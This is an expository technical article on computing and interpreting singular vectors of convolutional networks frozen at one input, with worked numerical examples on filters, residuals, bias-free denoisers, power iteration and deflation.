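# Singular vectors of learned convolutional operators: how they are computed, read as image filters, and misread

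## Background: a linear image operator and its paired patterns

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a long series of simple filtering steps, whose weights are learned from examples. Many such networks turn one image into another, for example by enlarging a small photograph (super-resolution), redrawing a photograph as a painting (image translation) or removing noise (denoising). Around any one input, such a network behaves much like a large matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method in linear algebra, splits a matrix into pairs of patterns. Each pair consists of an input image and the output image the matrix makes from it, with a number for the gain between them.

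Both patterns are images, so we can look at them. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this for super-resolution and image-translation networks in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, and reported patterns like wavelets, which are short, localised oscillations similar to those that drive cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Whether such a picture supports a conclusion about the network depends on what the decomposition computes. We can see much of this in a matrix with six entries.

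### Images, layers and matrices

A greyscale image is an array of numbers, one intensity per pixel. The textbook chapter *Linear Image Filtering*, by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, prints all 324 numbers of an 18-by-18-pixel image of a person walking in a street. Stacking the columns of the array on top of one another gives a single vector x, and cutting x back into columns restores the image. A colour image has three arrays, or channels, one for each colour, so its vector is three times as long.

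A convolutional layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the input pixels in a small window around the same position. The weights form the layer's kernel and are the same at every position. If the window is 5 by 5 pixels and every weight is 1/25, the layer blurs the image by local averaging. Layers inside a network usually have many channels, which no longer represent colours. Each output channel is a sum of convolutions, one for each input channel, plus a constant called the bias.

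Non-linear units separate the convolutions. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. An operation is linear if its output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. The ReLU fails the first condition, as Brian Wandell shows in *Linear systems* (2025) with the numbers 2 and −1. Applying the ReLU to their sum gives 1, but applying it to each number and adding the results gives 2 + 0 = 2.

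Rotating an image by 30 degrees, halving its size, turning it grey and defocusing it are all linear operations, as *Linear Image Filtering* points out. Rotation is not a convolution, however, because the offset between an output pixel and the input position it takes its value from varies across the image. Any linear operation can be represented by a matrix. For an input x with n pixels and an output y with N pixels, the operation is y = Fx, where F has N rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the weight of input pixel j in output pixel i.

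A network with ReLUs is not linear, but each ReLU works like a switch. If all the switches are held in the positions they take for a particular input image, the network reduces to y = Fx + r, where F is a matrix and r is a constant image. F is usually not a convolution, even if every layer is, because the switch positions differ across the image. Like the rotation, F is linear with weights that vary from place to place.

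### Receptive filters, projective filters and the transpose

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call each row of F a receptive filter and each column a projective filter. A row holds the weights applied to all the input pixels to compute one output pixel, and a column holds what one input pixel contributes to all the output pixels. A row has the shape of an input image and a column has the shape of an output image, so both can be displayed as pictures.

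The two readings are older than their names. Girod (2013), in *Linear Image Processing and Filtering*, presents them as interpretations of the same operation. In one, the output is a superposition of the responses to single bright pixels; in the other, each output pixel is a linear combination of input values. In optics, the column is the point spread function, the image a camera forms of a single point of light. The distinction matters little for a plain convolution because, away from the borders, all rows are shifted copies of one kernel and all columns are shifted copies of its mirror image. In the matrix of a whole network, both rows and columns can differ from pixel to pixel by more than a shift.

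The transpose Fᵀ exchanges the rows and columns of F. It takes an image of the output's size and returns one of the input's size, spreading each output pixel back over the input pixels that contributed to it, with the same weights. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe this as back-projection. Fᵀ is not in general an inverse of F, so back-projecting an output may not recover the input that produced it.

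### The decomposition

Every matrix, square or not, has a singular value decomposition

F = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are input patterns v₁, v₂, …, and those of U are output patterns u₁, u₂, …. Within each set, the patterns have length one and are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying two different patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Textbooks call v a right singular vector and u a left singular vector. For images, "input singular vector" and "output singular vector" are easier terms, and the 2019 literature calls them "eigen-input" and "eigen-output".

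Two equations tie a pair together:

Fv = σu and Fᵀu = σv.

Applying F to the pattern v gives the pattern u multiplied by σ, so Fv = σu. Back-projecting u gives v multiplied by the same σ, so Fᵀu = σv. (Navarrete Michelini and colleagues print these equations as u = σFv and v = σFᵀu, with σ on the wrong side.) Applying both steps to v gives FᵀFv = σ²v, which changes the strength of v but not its shape. Most images change shape under the same two steps.

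Gilbert Strang's textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* characterises the singular vectors without factorising F. Among all inputs of length one, v₁ is the one for which F produces the longest output, and σ₁ is the length of that output. v₂ is the unit-length input that produces the longest output among those orthogonal to v₁, and each later vector is defined the same way among inputs orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Length here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, so these vectors maximise the total energy of the output, whether or not the output looks like anything recognisable.

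The pairs also give a recipe for applying F to an arbitrary image x. Multiply x by v₁ pixel by pixel and add up the products, which measures how much of v₁ the image contains. Scale that amount by σ₁ and put down so much of u₁. Do the same for the remaining pairs and add the results:

Fx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

Dividing the two pair equations by σ, where σ is not zero, shows how the pairs relate to the two kinds of filter:

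v = Fᵀu/σ and u = Fv/σ.

The product Fᵀu is a sum of the rows of F, weighted by the pixel values of u. An input singular vector is thus a weighted sum of the receptive filters of all output pixels where u is nonzero. Similarly, an output singular vector is a sum of projective filters weighted by the pixel values of v. Neither is the filter of any one pixel. A reader who sees a printed v and says "the network applies this filter" at some place in the image mistakes a pattern of the whole operator for one of its rows.

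### A two-pixel image and a three-pixel output

For example, an upscaler could take two input pixels, (a, b), and insert their sum between them. The output is (a, a + b, b), so the matrix F has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). These rows are the receptive filters, which give the weight of each input pixel in an output pixel. The outer output pixels each depend on one input pixel, and the middle one depends on both. The columns, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), are the projective filters, and they show that each input pixel contributes to two neighbouring output pixels.

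To find the pairs, form FᵀF, whose entries are the products of the columns with one another. Each column multiplied by itself gives 2 and the two columns multiplied together give 1, so FᵀF has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Applied to (1, 1) it returns (3, 3), and applied to (1, −1) it returns (1, −1). Both patterns keep their shape, with factors 3 and 1, and those factors are the squares of the singular values. Scaled to length one, the two input patterns are

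v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 with σ₁ = √3, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 with σ₂ = 1.

To get the output patterns, we apply F to each input pattern and divide the result by its length. The first input becomes (1, 2, 1)/√2, which has length √3, so u₁ = (1, 2, 1)/√6. The second becomes (1, 0, −1)/√2, which already has length one, so u₂ = (1, 0, −1)/√2.

The first pair represents shared brightness. The upscaler turns two equally bright pixels into a hump that peaks in the middle, and it amplifies this input most. The second pair represents contrast. The upscaler turns a positive pixel next to a negative one of equal magnitude into a slope that crosses zero at the centre, with the same total energy as the input.

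We can check the sums of filters for the first pair. Weighting the three rows by the entries of u₁ gives (3, 3)/√6, and dividing by √3 gives (1, 1)/√2, which is v₁. Weighting the two columns by the entries of v₁ gives (1, 2, 1)/√2, and dividing by √3 again gives u₁. v₁ happens to have the same shape as the middle row, but v₂ doesn't have the shape of any row, and neither output pattern has the shape of a column.

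The second pair contains a negative value, even though every weight in F is 0 or 1 and the upscaler never subtracts. The minus sign appears because v₂ must be orthogonal to v₁. If all the pixels of v₁ are positive, any pattern orthogonal to it must have pixels of both signs. So alternating light and dark in a singular vector is not, by itself, evidence that the operator contains an alternating filter.

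An image usually mixes the pairs. The input (5, 3), for example, is the sum of a common part (4, 4) and a contrast part (1, −1). The operator maps these to (4, 8, 4) and (1, 0, −1), which add up to the output (5, 8, 3). A single lit pixel, (1, 0), is also a mixture. It contains equal amounts of v₁ and v₂, so the projective filter (1, 1, 0) is half of (1, 2, 1) plus half of (1, 0, −1). Back-projecting the output (5, 8, 3) gives (13, 11), which is neither the original image nor a multiple of it.

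No input can produce the third output direction, (1, −1, 1)/√3, because the middle pixel always equals the sum of the outer two. Any upscaler has such unreachable patterns, because the number of pairs with non-zero gain cannot exceed the smaller of the input and output pixel counts. A network that enlarges an image fourfold in width and in height has sixteen output pixels for each input pixel, so its matrix can reach at most a sixteenth of the dimensions of the output space.

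### What the leading pairs approximate

In practice, people look at only the first few pairs out of many thousands, and a theorem of Eckart and Young gives a reason to start with them. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Let F_k be the sum of the first k terms above. No other matrix of rank k or less is closer to F. *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2025) gives the size of the error, F − F_k, in two norms. Its spectral norm, the length of the largest error that any input of length one can cause, is σₖ₊₁. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is the square root of σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + ….

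For the small upscaler, F₁ has the rows (½, ½), (1, 1) and (½, ½), and the error is 1 in both measures. The squared entries of F sum to 4, and the first pair accounts for 3 of that, so by this count F₁ approximates F fairly well. For the image (5, 3), F₁ produces (4, 8, 4), which is close to the correct output, (5, 8, 3). For the image (1, −1), however, F₁ produces (0, 0, 0), because F acts on that image only through the second pair.

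The theorem concerns the operator, with all input directions weighted equally. It does not guarantee that the leading pairs account for what the network does to a given photograph, which also depends on how much of each v the photograph contains. Even for the operator itself, how much the leading pairs cover depends on how fast the singular values fall. If they fall slowly, the ten strongest pairs out of many thousands cover only a small part of the operator.

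### Singular vectors and eigenvectors

The names "eigen-input" and "eigen-output" are easily confused with eigenvectors of F. In the 2019 literature, an eigen-input is an eigenvector of the round trip FᵀF, and generally not of F. An eigenvector of F is an input e that F maps to a multiple of itself, Fe = λe. This requires the input and output to have the same number of pixels, so the upscaler has no eigenvectors. Strang's chapter also notes that eigenvectors are usually not orthogonal and that a square matrix may not have enough of them. The singular value decomposition avoids all three problems by using one set of patterns for the input and another for the output.

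Even for a square matrix, eigenvectors and singular vectors can give completely different descriptions. Strang gives a 4 × 4 matrix that can be read as an operator on a row of four pixels. It moves the second, third and fourth pixels one place to the left, multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3, and discards the first. All its eigenvalues are zero, and its only eigenvector is a lit first pixel, which it erases. The eigenvalues and eigenvector therefore don't describe what happens to the other three pixels. The singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the pairs of singular vectors describe the operator exactly: a lit fourth pixel becomes a lit third pixel three times as bright, a lit third pixel becomes a lit second pixel twice as bright, and so on down the row.

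The course notes *A Course on Numerical Linear Algebra* remark that eigenvalues are relevant when a matrix is applied repeatedly. This operator's eigenvalues are all zero, and applying it four times does leave a black image. But an image network normally runs once, and for a single pass the singular values are the relevant numbers. They are also less sensitive to small changes in the matrix. When Strang changes one corner entry from 0 to 1/60,000, all four eigenvalues move from zero to a distance of 1/10 from it, while only the last singular value changes, from 0 to 1/60,000.

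The two decompositions coincide when F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Symmetry means that each receptive filter equals the projective filter at the same pixel. When both conditions hold, each u with non-zero gain is the same image as its v. If a symmetric F has a negative eigenvalue, the corresponding u and v are photographic negatives of each other, and the gain is still positive. An upscaler's matrix is not square, so it cannot be symmetric. A network that preserves image size can meet both conditions, but whether a trained one comes close has to be measured.

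## Turning a network into a matrix at one input

The matrix and the constant image that remain when a network's switches are held fixed both depend on the image that set the switches. If that image is x₀, the frozen network is

y = F(x₀)x + r(x₀),

where F(x₀) is the frozen operator and r(x₀) is the residual. At x = x₀ the frozen network reproduces the real output exactly. For other images it may not.

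### What to hold fixed

The switch positions of a ReLU layer form a mask, with a 1 for each positive input and a 0 for every other input. The frozen layer multiplies its inputs by this mask. *Understanding Convolutional Networks Using Linear Interpreters* (Michelini, 2019) treats max-pooling and instance normalisation in the same way. Max-pooling shrinks an array by keeping the largest value in each small group. From the group (3, 7, 2, 5) it keeps the 7, so the frozen version always copies the second value, even if another value in the group is larger for a new input. Instance normalisation subtracts a channel's mean, taken over the whole image, and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Freezing fixes the mean and standard deviation at their values for x₀. The division then becomes part of F, and the subtraction adds a constant to r.

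Batch normalisation usually needs no freezing, because at test time it uses statistics stored during training. But the network has to be in test mode. Otherwise, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) warns, dropout would switch off a different random set of units on every pass.

For a plain chain of layers, F and r have explicit formulas. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the matrices of three convolutions, b₁, b₂ and b₃ their biases, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ the recorded masks, written as diagonal matrices. Then

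F = M₃W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁

r = M₃b₃ + M₃W₃M₂b₂ + M₃W₃M₂W₂M₁b₁.

F is the product of the masked weights, with the first layer on the right because it acts first. Each term of r is the masked bias of one layer, carried forward through the later layers. Both formulas extend to deeper chains in the same way. The biases don't appear in the formula for F, but they affect F by helping determine which units are on.

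### From Deep Filter Visualization to the LinearScope

The formula first appeared in work on enlarging images. Navarrete Michelini and Liu (2017), in *Convolutional Networks with MuxOut Layers as Multi-rate Systems for Image Upscaling*, defined the mask of a unit as its output divided by its input, and proved that fixed masks turn the network into a matrix plus a constant. A year later, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Multigrid Backprojection Super-Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, named the procedure Deep Filter Visualization. It has four steps:

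1. Run the network on x₀ and store the gain of every non-linear unit.
2. Replace each unit by multiplication with its stored gain.
3. Feed in a black image. The output is r.
4. Feed in an image with one lit pixel and subtract r. The result is the column of F for that pixel, its projective filter.

The main difficulty is storing the gains. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the ReLU activations take up 58 GB for VGG-19, an image classifier, 90 GB for CycleGAN, an image-translation network, and 4,147 GB for EDSR, a large super-resolution network. Their LinearScope avoids this storage by sending x₀ and a probe image through the network together. Every unit processes x₀ as usual, and at each non-linear unit the LinearScope reads the mask from x₀, applies it to the probe and discards it. They estimated a speed-up of between 2 and 10,000 times from the typical speeds of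 memory and disks rather than from a timed comparison. In *Multi-Grid Back-Projection Networks* (2021), the method handled a super-resolution network with more than 20 million parameters.

### A matrix that changes with the input

A network with two input pixels (p, q), three hidden units and two output pixels is enough to show how F depends on the image. The hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p), h₃ = ReLU(p + q − 1),

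and the outputs are h₁ + h₃ and h₂ + h₃.

At the input (2, 1), the three units receive 1, −1 and 2, so the first and third are on and the second is off. The output is (3, 2). With the switches fixed in these positions, the first output is (p − q) + (p + q − 1) = 2p − 1 and the second is p + q − 1. So F has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and r is (−1, −1). As a check, F maps (2, 1) to (4, 3), and adding r gives (3, 2).

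At the input (1, 2), the first unit is off and the second is on. F now has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), while r is still (−1, −1).

The leading input singular vector is about (0.97, 0.23) at the first input and (0.23, 0.97) at the second, with a gain of 2.29 at both. The same network therefore responds mainly to the left pixel at the first input and mainly to the right pixel at the second.

This can happen even when the two inputs are close together. The first two units switch where p = q, and the inputs (1.51, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51) lie on either side of that line. Their outputs, (2.02, 2) and (2, 2.02), are almost the same, yet their leading input patterns point 63 degrees apart. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with the input, but its matrix jumps whenever a unit switches. The example proves that large jumps are possible, but they may not be typical, because one switch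 may matter very little in a network with millions of units.

Trained super-resolution networks adapt their filters strongly to the image, whereas a bicubic upscaler has fixed weights and uses the same filter everywhere in every photograph. In the 2018 experiments by Navarrete Michelini and colleagues, the projective filters were narrow and symmetric in flat areas, much like those of a standard upscaler, and became elongated near sharp lines. Around a baboon's eye, one filter showed the shape of the eye and waves along the wrinkles. The larger network in *Multi-Grid Back-Projection Networks* had filters that followed strands of hair and the edges of fingers for several hundred pixels. A printed singular vector of a trained network therefore means little without the image used to freeze the network.

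### Freezing is not the same as taking derivatives

There is another common way to get a matrix from a network at x₀. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and the first-order Taylor expansion uses it to approximate the network near x₀:

f(x) ≈ Jx + (f(x₀) − Jx₀).

This also has the form of a matrix plus a constant and is also exact at x₀. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues distinguish the two, preferring the word "freezing" to "linearization" because they do not seek an approximation. For ReLUs and max-pooling, the two give the same result, because the slope of a ReLU equals its mask value and a small change to a pooled group reaches the output only through the group's largest value.

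The exceptions are ties and exact zeros. The 2018 paper sets the gain of a unit with input 0 to 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* notes that standard software instead takes the derivative of a ReLU at 0 to be 0. In the small network, the input (1, 1) gives the first two units an input of exactly 0. With the first convention, F has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both singular values are 2. With the second, both rows are (1, 1), and the singular values are 2 and 0. Both matrices give the correct output, (2, 2). In photographs, such zeros are rare unless large areas are black and the layers have no biases.

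For a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the two matrices differ almost everywhere. At z = 2 the output is 0.881. Freezing stores the ratio of output to input, 0.440, while the slope of the curve there is only 0.105. If z rises to 2.1, the true output and the Taylor approximation are both 0.891, but the frozen version gives 0.925. The ratio changes most sharply near zero. It is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, although the sigmoid hardly changes between them. At z = 0 no finite gain can produce the correct output of 0.5, so setting the gain to 1 fails there.

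Instance normalisation shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a channel has two pixels with values 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the output is (−1, 1). The frozen layer subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so its matrix is the identity. The Jacobian, however, is zero, because the output is (−1, 1) whenever the second pixel is brighter than the first, and a small change to either pixel has no effect.

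With more pixels the Jacobian is no longer zero, but it still removes two patterns completely. If s is the standard deviation, n the number of pixels and y the normalised output, its entry for output pixel i and input pixel j is

(1/s)(δᵢⱼ − 1/n − yᵢyⱼ/n),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The second term comes from differentiating the mean and the third from differentiating the standard deviation. The layer doesn't respond to a uniform change in brightness or to a change in the channel's contrast. The frozen layer amplifies both by 1/s, like any other pattern. A leading singular vector of a frozen network can therefore contain a pattern that the real normalisation layer would cancel.

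The frozen layer also treats each pixel separately, whereas the Jacobian connects every pair of pixels. In the 2019 paper, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found receptive filters in CycleGAN that sometimes covered the whole image, and wrote that only instance normalisation, which carries global information, made this possible. However, if their code froze the mean and the variance as they describe, the normalisation layers could have influenced the size of the filters' weights, but the connections between distant pixels must have come from other layers.

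Any matrix A can reproduce the output at x₀ if the constant f(x₀) − Ax₀ is added to Ax₀, so matching the output does not determine which matrix to use. Requiring part of the network to be frozen still leaves choices. If a unit multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, freezing one gives a different matrix from freezing the other.

Language models contain many such products. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held one factor of each product constant, along with the normalisation variances, and called the result the "detached" Jacobian. Multiplying this matrix by the input reproduced the model's output with a relative error of around one in a million at 32-bit precision, while multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not. But this comparison omits the constant term of the Taylor expansion, and adding it would make the ordinary Jacobian's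 result exact at that input too. The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, whereas the detached one, as Golden notes, is accurate only at the input itself.

The singular vectors that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues printed for EDSR and CycleGAN come from matrices made by freezing each network's non-linear units at one input. If a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs, these vectors also show how the output responds to a small change in the image, but CycleGAN's don't because it uses instance normalisation. The denoiser pictures in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) come from Jacobians of ReLU networks, so they describe both the frozen matrix and the response to a small change.

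### What the residual supplies

The singular value decomposition applies to F and ignores r. How much of the output that leaves out varies greatly with the task.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured the residual's share for 21 pre-trained image classifiers on 100 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier outputs a score for each class, and on average the residual supplied 78.5% of the score in AlexNet, 85.5% in VGG-19, 91.6% in Inception v3 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. The standard deviation across images was 15.8 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.0 for DenseNet-161. They write in the main paper that the share rises in architectures with better benchmark results, but the full figures only partly support this, since the share was 83.7% in ResNet-34 and 81.1% in the much deeper ResNet-152.

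The layer formula shows where these contributions enter. In VGG-19, most came from the biases of the first two layers and of the three layers before the final fully connected layers. In versions of VGG trained with batch normalisation, the main contribution came from just before those fully connected layers.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), by Srinivas and Fleuret, reached the same split from derivatives. In a ReLU network without biases, each score equals its gradient multiplied by the image. Each bias adds a term equal to the bias multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to it, and these terms sum to the remainder. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) contains a theorem of the same form.

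F matters even when the residual share is 95%, because in a ReLU network F is also the Jacobian and so determines how the score responds to a small change in the image. The share also depends on which image counts as zero. If pixel values are measured from a reference image m, so that x = m + x′, the frozen network becomes Fx′ + (Fm + r). F stays the same, but the residual changes from r to Fm + r. For the small network with m = (½, ½), Fm is (1, 1) at both inputs, which cancels r exactly. Software for many classifiers subtracts an average colour from each photograph, so their zero image is a uniform colour rather than black, and the percentages depend on that convention as well as on the networks.

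In super-resolution the residuals were small. The 2018 paper by Navarrete Michelini and colleagues reports that they mainly helped with textures and fine detail, and the 2019 paper found the same for EDSR, though neither gives a percentage. This may be partly by design, because the 2018 network adds corrections to the output of a classic upscaler, which is linear and so belongs entirely to F. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues report larger residuals in CycleGAN. Its instance normalisation layers probably contribute, since each frozen mean adds a constant to r even without biases.

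### One class score gives one pair

For a single class score from a classifier, F has only one row, g, with one entry per image pixel. It therefore has at most one singular pair with non-zero gain. The input singular vector is g divided by its length, the gain is that length, and the output singular vector is the number 1. The decomposition adds no information to g, which in a ReLU network is the gradient of the score.

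Navarrete Michelini and colleagues expected this row to look like a template of the object in the photograph, because an image that resembles x₀ would give a large product with x₀. In their experiments, the row did not look like such a template. Keeping all 1,000 class scores of an ImageNet classifier allows up to 1,000 pairs, but each output pattern is then a list of scores and not an image, so the method is more informative for networks that produce images.

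### Removing the biases

Mohan and colleagues found that the residual r in denoisers could be small or very large, depending on the amount of noise. (They call r the "net bias" and use "residual" for the noise the network removes.) They trained DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on images with a limited range of noise levels. Within that range, r was small and F did most of the denoising. Beyond it, r grew sharply and the network left much of the noise in place.

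Their remedy was to train networks with no additive constants, including those in batch normalisation. For a chain of ReLU layers every term in the formula for r contains a bias, so r is zero and the output is simply F(x₀)x₀. Such a network also obeys a scaling rule. For any α ≥ 0,

f(αy) = αf(y).

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α does not change the input's sign, so ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). Every layer's output is therefore multiplied by α, including in networks with skip connections, which add or join the outputs of different layers. Every mask stays the same, so an image has the same F as a brighter copy made by multiplying all its pixels by α.

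The small network fails this test because of its single bias. It turns (2, 1) into (3, 2), so it should turn (0.4, 0.2), which is one fifth as bright, into (0.6, 0.4). It gives (0.2, 0) instead, because the darker input switches off the third unit. Without the −1 in that unit, the outputs are (4, 3) and (0.8, 0.6), and the second is one fifth of the first.

Mohan and colleagues compared four denoising architectures with and without biases. The two versions performed similarly at noise levels within the training range, but only the bias-free ones worked well outside it, even at more than ten times the highest training level. The bias-free versions did not generalise in the same way to unfamiliar amounts of blur. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) still uses the bias-free construction as a baseline.

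Classifiers can also do without biases, even though standard ones use them heavily and have large residual shares. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet without biases, and accuracy fell "only marginally". *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) shows that the scaling rule also guarantees that a bias-free classifier's prediction does not change with the image's contrast.

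Removing the biases removes r, but it doesn't make the network linear. Mohan and colleagues write at one point that a bias-free network is "strictly linear", which is true only while the masks stay fixed. The bias-free version of the small network turns (2, 1) into (4, 3) and (1, 2) into (3, 4). If it were linear, it would turn the sum of those inputs, (3, 3), into (7, 7), but it gives (6, 6). Its F is the same as before at each of the two inputs, so the leading pattern still changes from (0.97, 0.23) at the first to (0.23, 0.97) at the second. In their discussion, Mohan and colleagues call the analysis "very local", because small changes to an image alter the activation pattern and therefore the matrix.

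## Computing the pairs without storing the matrix

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If a network returns an image of the same size, its matrix F has 196,608 rows and as many columns, or about 38.7 billion entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take up 155 GB for a single input image. A fourfold upscaler has sixteen times as many rows, so its matrix for an input of this size would take up about 2.5 TB.

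A program can compute the matrix one column at a time without storing it. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues computed more than two rows and columns of EDSR's matrix per second on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. At two columns a second, 196,608 columns would take 27 hours. Replaying the network from recorded activations doesn't help, because the recording for EDSR takes terabytes. The leading pairs, however, require only two operations, multiplying F by an image the size of the input and multiplying Fᵀ by an image the size of the output.

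### The two products

Sending v through the frozen network as the probe image and subtracting the residual r gives Fv. In a ReLU network, a Jacobian-vector product gives the same result. Automatic differentiation software computes this product by carrying the derivative in the direction v through the layers alongside the ordinary values, much as the LinearScope carries its probe.

Multiplying the frozen network's output by u pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a single number, uᵀ(Fx + r), whose gradient with respect to the probe x is Fᵀu. One backward pass therefore computes the back-projection without the transposed layers having to be written out. Backpropagation normally keeps the activations of the forward pass it differentiates, so this step uses some of the memory that the LinearScope saves.

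The gradient must be taken with respect to the probe, with x₀ held fixed. Differentiating the ordinary network with respect to x₀ instead gives Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian. This equals Fᵀu in a ReLU network, but not in CycleGAN, because of its instance normalisation. Code that multiplies by the frozen F in the forward step and by Jᵀ in the backward step therefore doesn't compute the singular vector pairs of either matrix. Comparing uᵀ(Fv) with vᵀ(Fᵀu) for two random images u and v reveals the mistake, since the two must agree.

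### The power method

An input singular vector keeps its shape under the round trip FᵀF, which multiplies it by σ². The power method repeats the round trip until the pattern with the largest σ² dominates. With ‖v‖ for the length of v, the steps are:

1. Fill v with random numbers from a normal distribution and scale it to length one.
2. Compute u = Fv.
3. Compute w = Fᵀu.
4. Replace v by w/‖w‖.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until v stops changing. Then set σ = ‖Fv‖ and u = Fv/σ.

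The scaling in step 4 keeps the numbers within range without changing the direction of v. With σ₁ = 3, a hundred round trips without it would multiply v by about 10⁹⁵, but the largest 32-bit floating-point numbers are only about 10³⁸.

For the two-pixel upscaler, which inserts the sum of its two inputs between them, successive round trips from (1, 0) give the directions (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), which approach v₁ = (1, 1)/√2. The starting vector contains equal parts of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each round trip triples the (1, 1) part and leaves the (1, −1) part unchanged, so the ratio of the second to the first falls to 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27.

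After two round trips, v is still 6.3 degrees from v₁, but ‖Fv‖ is 1.725, within 0.4% of the true gain of 1.732. The gain converges sooner because its error is proportional to the square of the error in v. So a stable σ is only weak evidence that v has converged.

For a general matrix, write the random start as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …. After t round trips it has become a multiple of

c₁v₁ + c₂(σ₂/σ₁)²ᵗv₂ + c₃(σ₃/σ₁)²ᵗv₃ + …

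Each step multiplies the share of v₂ by (σ₂/σ₁)². The share falls to 1% of its initial value in about 22 steps if σ₂/σ₁ is 0.9, and in about 229 steps if the ratio is 0.99.

These counts are too low for images. In 196,608 dimensions, a random starting vector of length one typically has a component of only about 1/443 along v₁. If all the other gains were 0.9 of the first, the part along the other directions would need about 51 steps to fall to 1% of the part along v₁, and at 0.99 it would need about 532. The true number lies in between, depending on how many singular values are close to the largest.

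Even a few round trips suppress the patterns with small gains, so a vector that has not converged usually looks like a blend of the strong patterns, in random proportions, rather than noise. If v₁ sits on one eye in a portrait and v₂ on the other, the blend shows both eyes, and a reader may conclude that the network links them. Another random start would give a different blend. If the two gains are exactly equal, more steps won't separate the vectors, because every blend of v₁ and v₂ is itself a singular vector.

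### Momentum

De Sa, He and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Stochastic Power Iteration*, reduce the number of steps by subtracting a multiple of the previous vector. Applied to FᵀF, their update is

w = FᵀFv − βv₋,

where v₋ is the vector from the step before. Both w and v are then divided by ‖w‖, so that they keep their relative size. The best value of β is σ₂⁴/4, for which their theorem gives an error that shrinks at each step by

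σ₂² / (σ₁² + √(σ₁⁴ − σ₂⁴)).

For a ratio of 0.9, this factor is 0.51, compared with 0.81 for the plain method, and the number of steps falls from 22 to about 7. For a ratio of 0.99, the number falls from 229 to about 23. However, β depends on σ₂, which is unknown at the start, and the theorem does not hold if 2√β reaches σ₁². De Sa and colleagues offer a heuristic for adjusting β during the run.

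Navarrete Michelini and colleagues adopted this method, but their printed algorithm needs two corrections. It takes a momentum value as input and then sets it to zero in the first line, so following it literally gives the plain power method. With non-zero momentum, estimating σ² as vᵀw is wrong because w includes the subtracted momentum term. For the two-pixel upscaler with the best β, 1/4, the estimate converges to 2.91 when σ₁² is 3. Computing σ as ‖Fv‖ avoids this error. The algorithm also runs for a fixed number of steps without checking whether v has converged.

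### Later pairs by deflation

To find the second pair, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues subtract the first from the operator and run the same algorithm again. The matrix F − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ has the same pairs as F, except that the gain of the first is zero. This deflation doesn't require storing a matrix either. Applying the deflated operator to an image x gives Fx − σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁, and applying its transpose to y gives Fᵀy − σ₁(u₁ᵀy)v₁. They find each later pair the same way, after subtracting all the earlier ones.

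An error in the first pair carries over to the second. Suppose we stop the upscaler's iteration at (5, 4), with σ = 1.725 and u = Fv/σ. Deflation then removes the direction (5, 4) instead of (1, 1). The only input direction left is the orthogonal one, (4, −5), so the second run returns it no matter how many iterations we use. This vector is 6.3 degrees off the true (1, −1), the same error as in the first vector, and its gain is 1.012 instead of 1. The two computed vectors are still orthogonal, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the procedure makes them orthogonal regardless of the error.

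With more than two pairs the errors can grow. Liao, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, bounded the growth for symmetric matrices such as FᵀF. Whatever method finds the individual vectors, each further deflation multiplies earlier errors in the bound by

3 + 2λⱼ/(λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁), with λⱼ = σⱼ².

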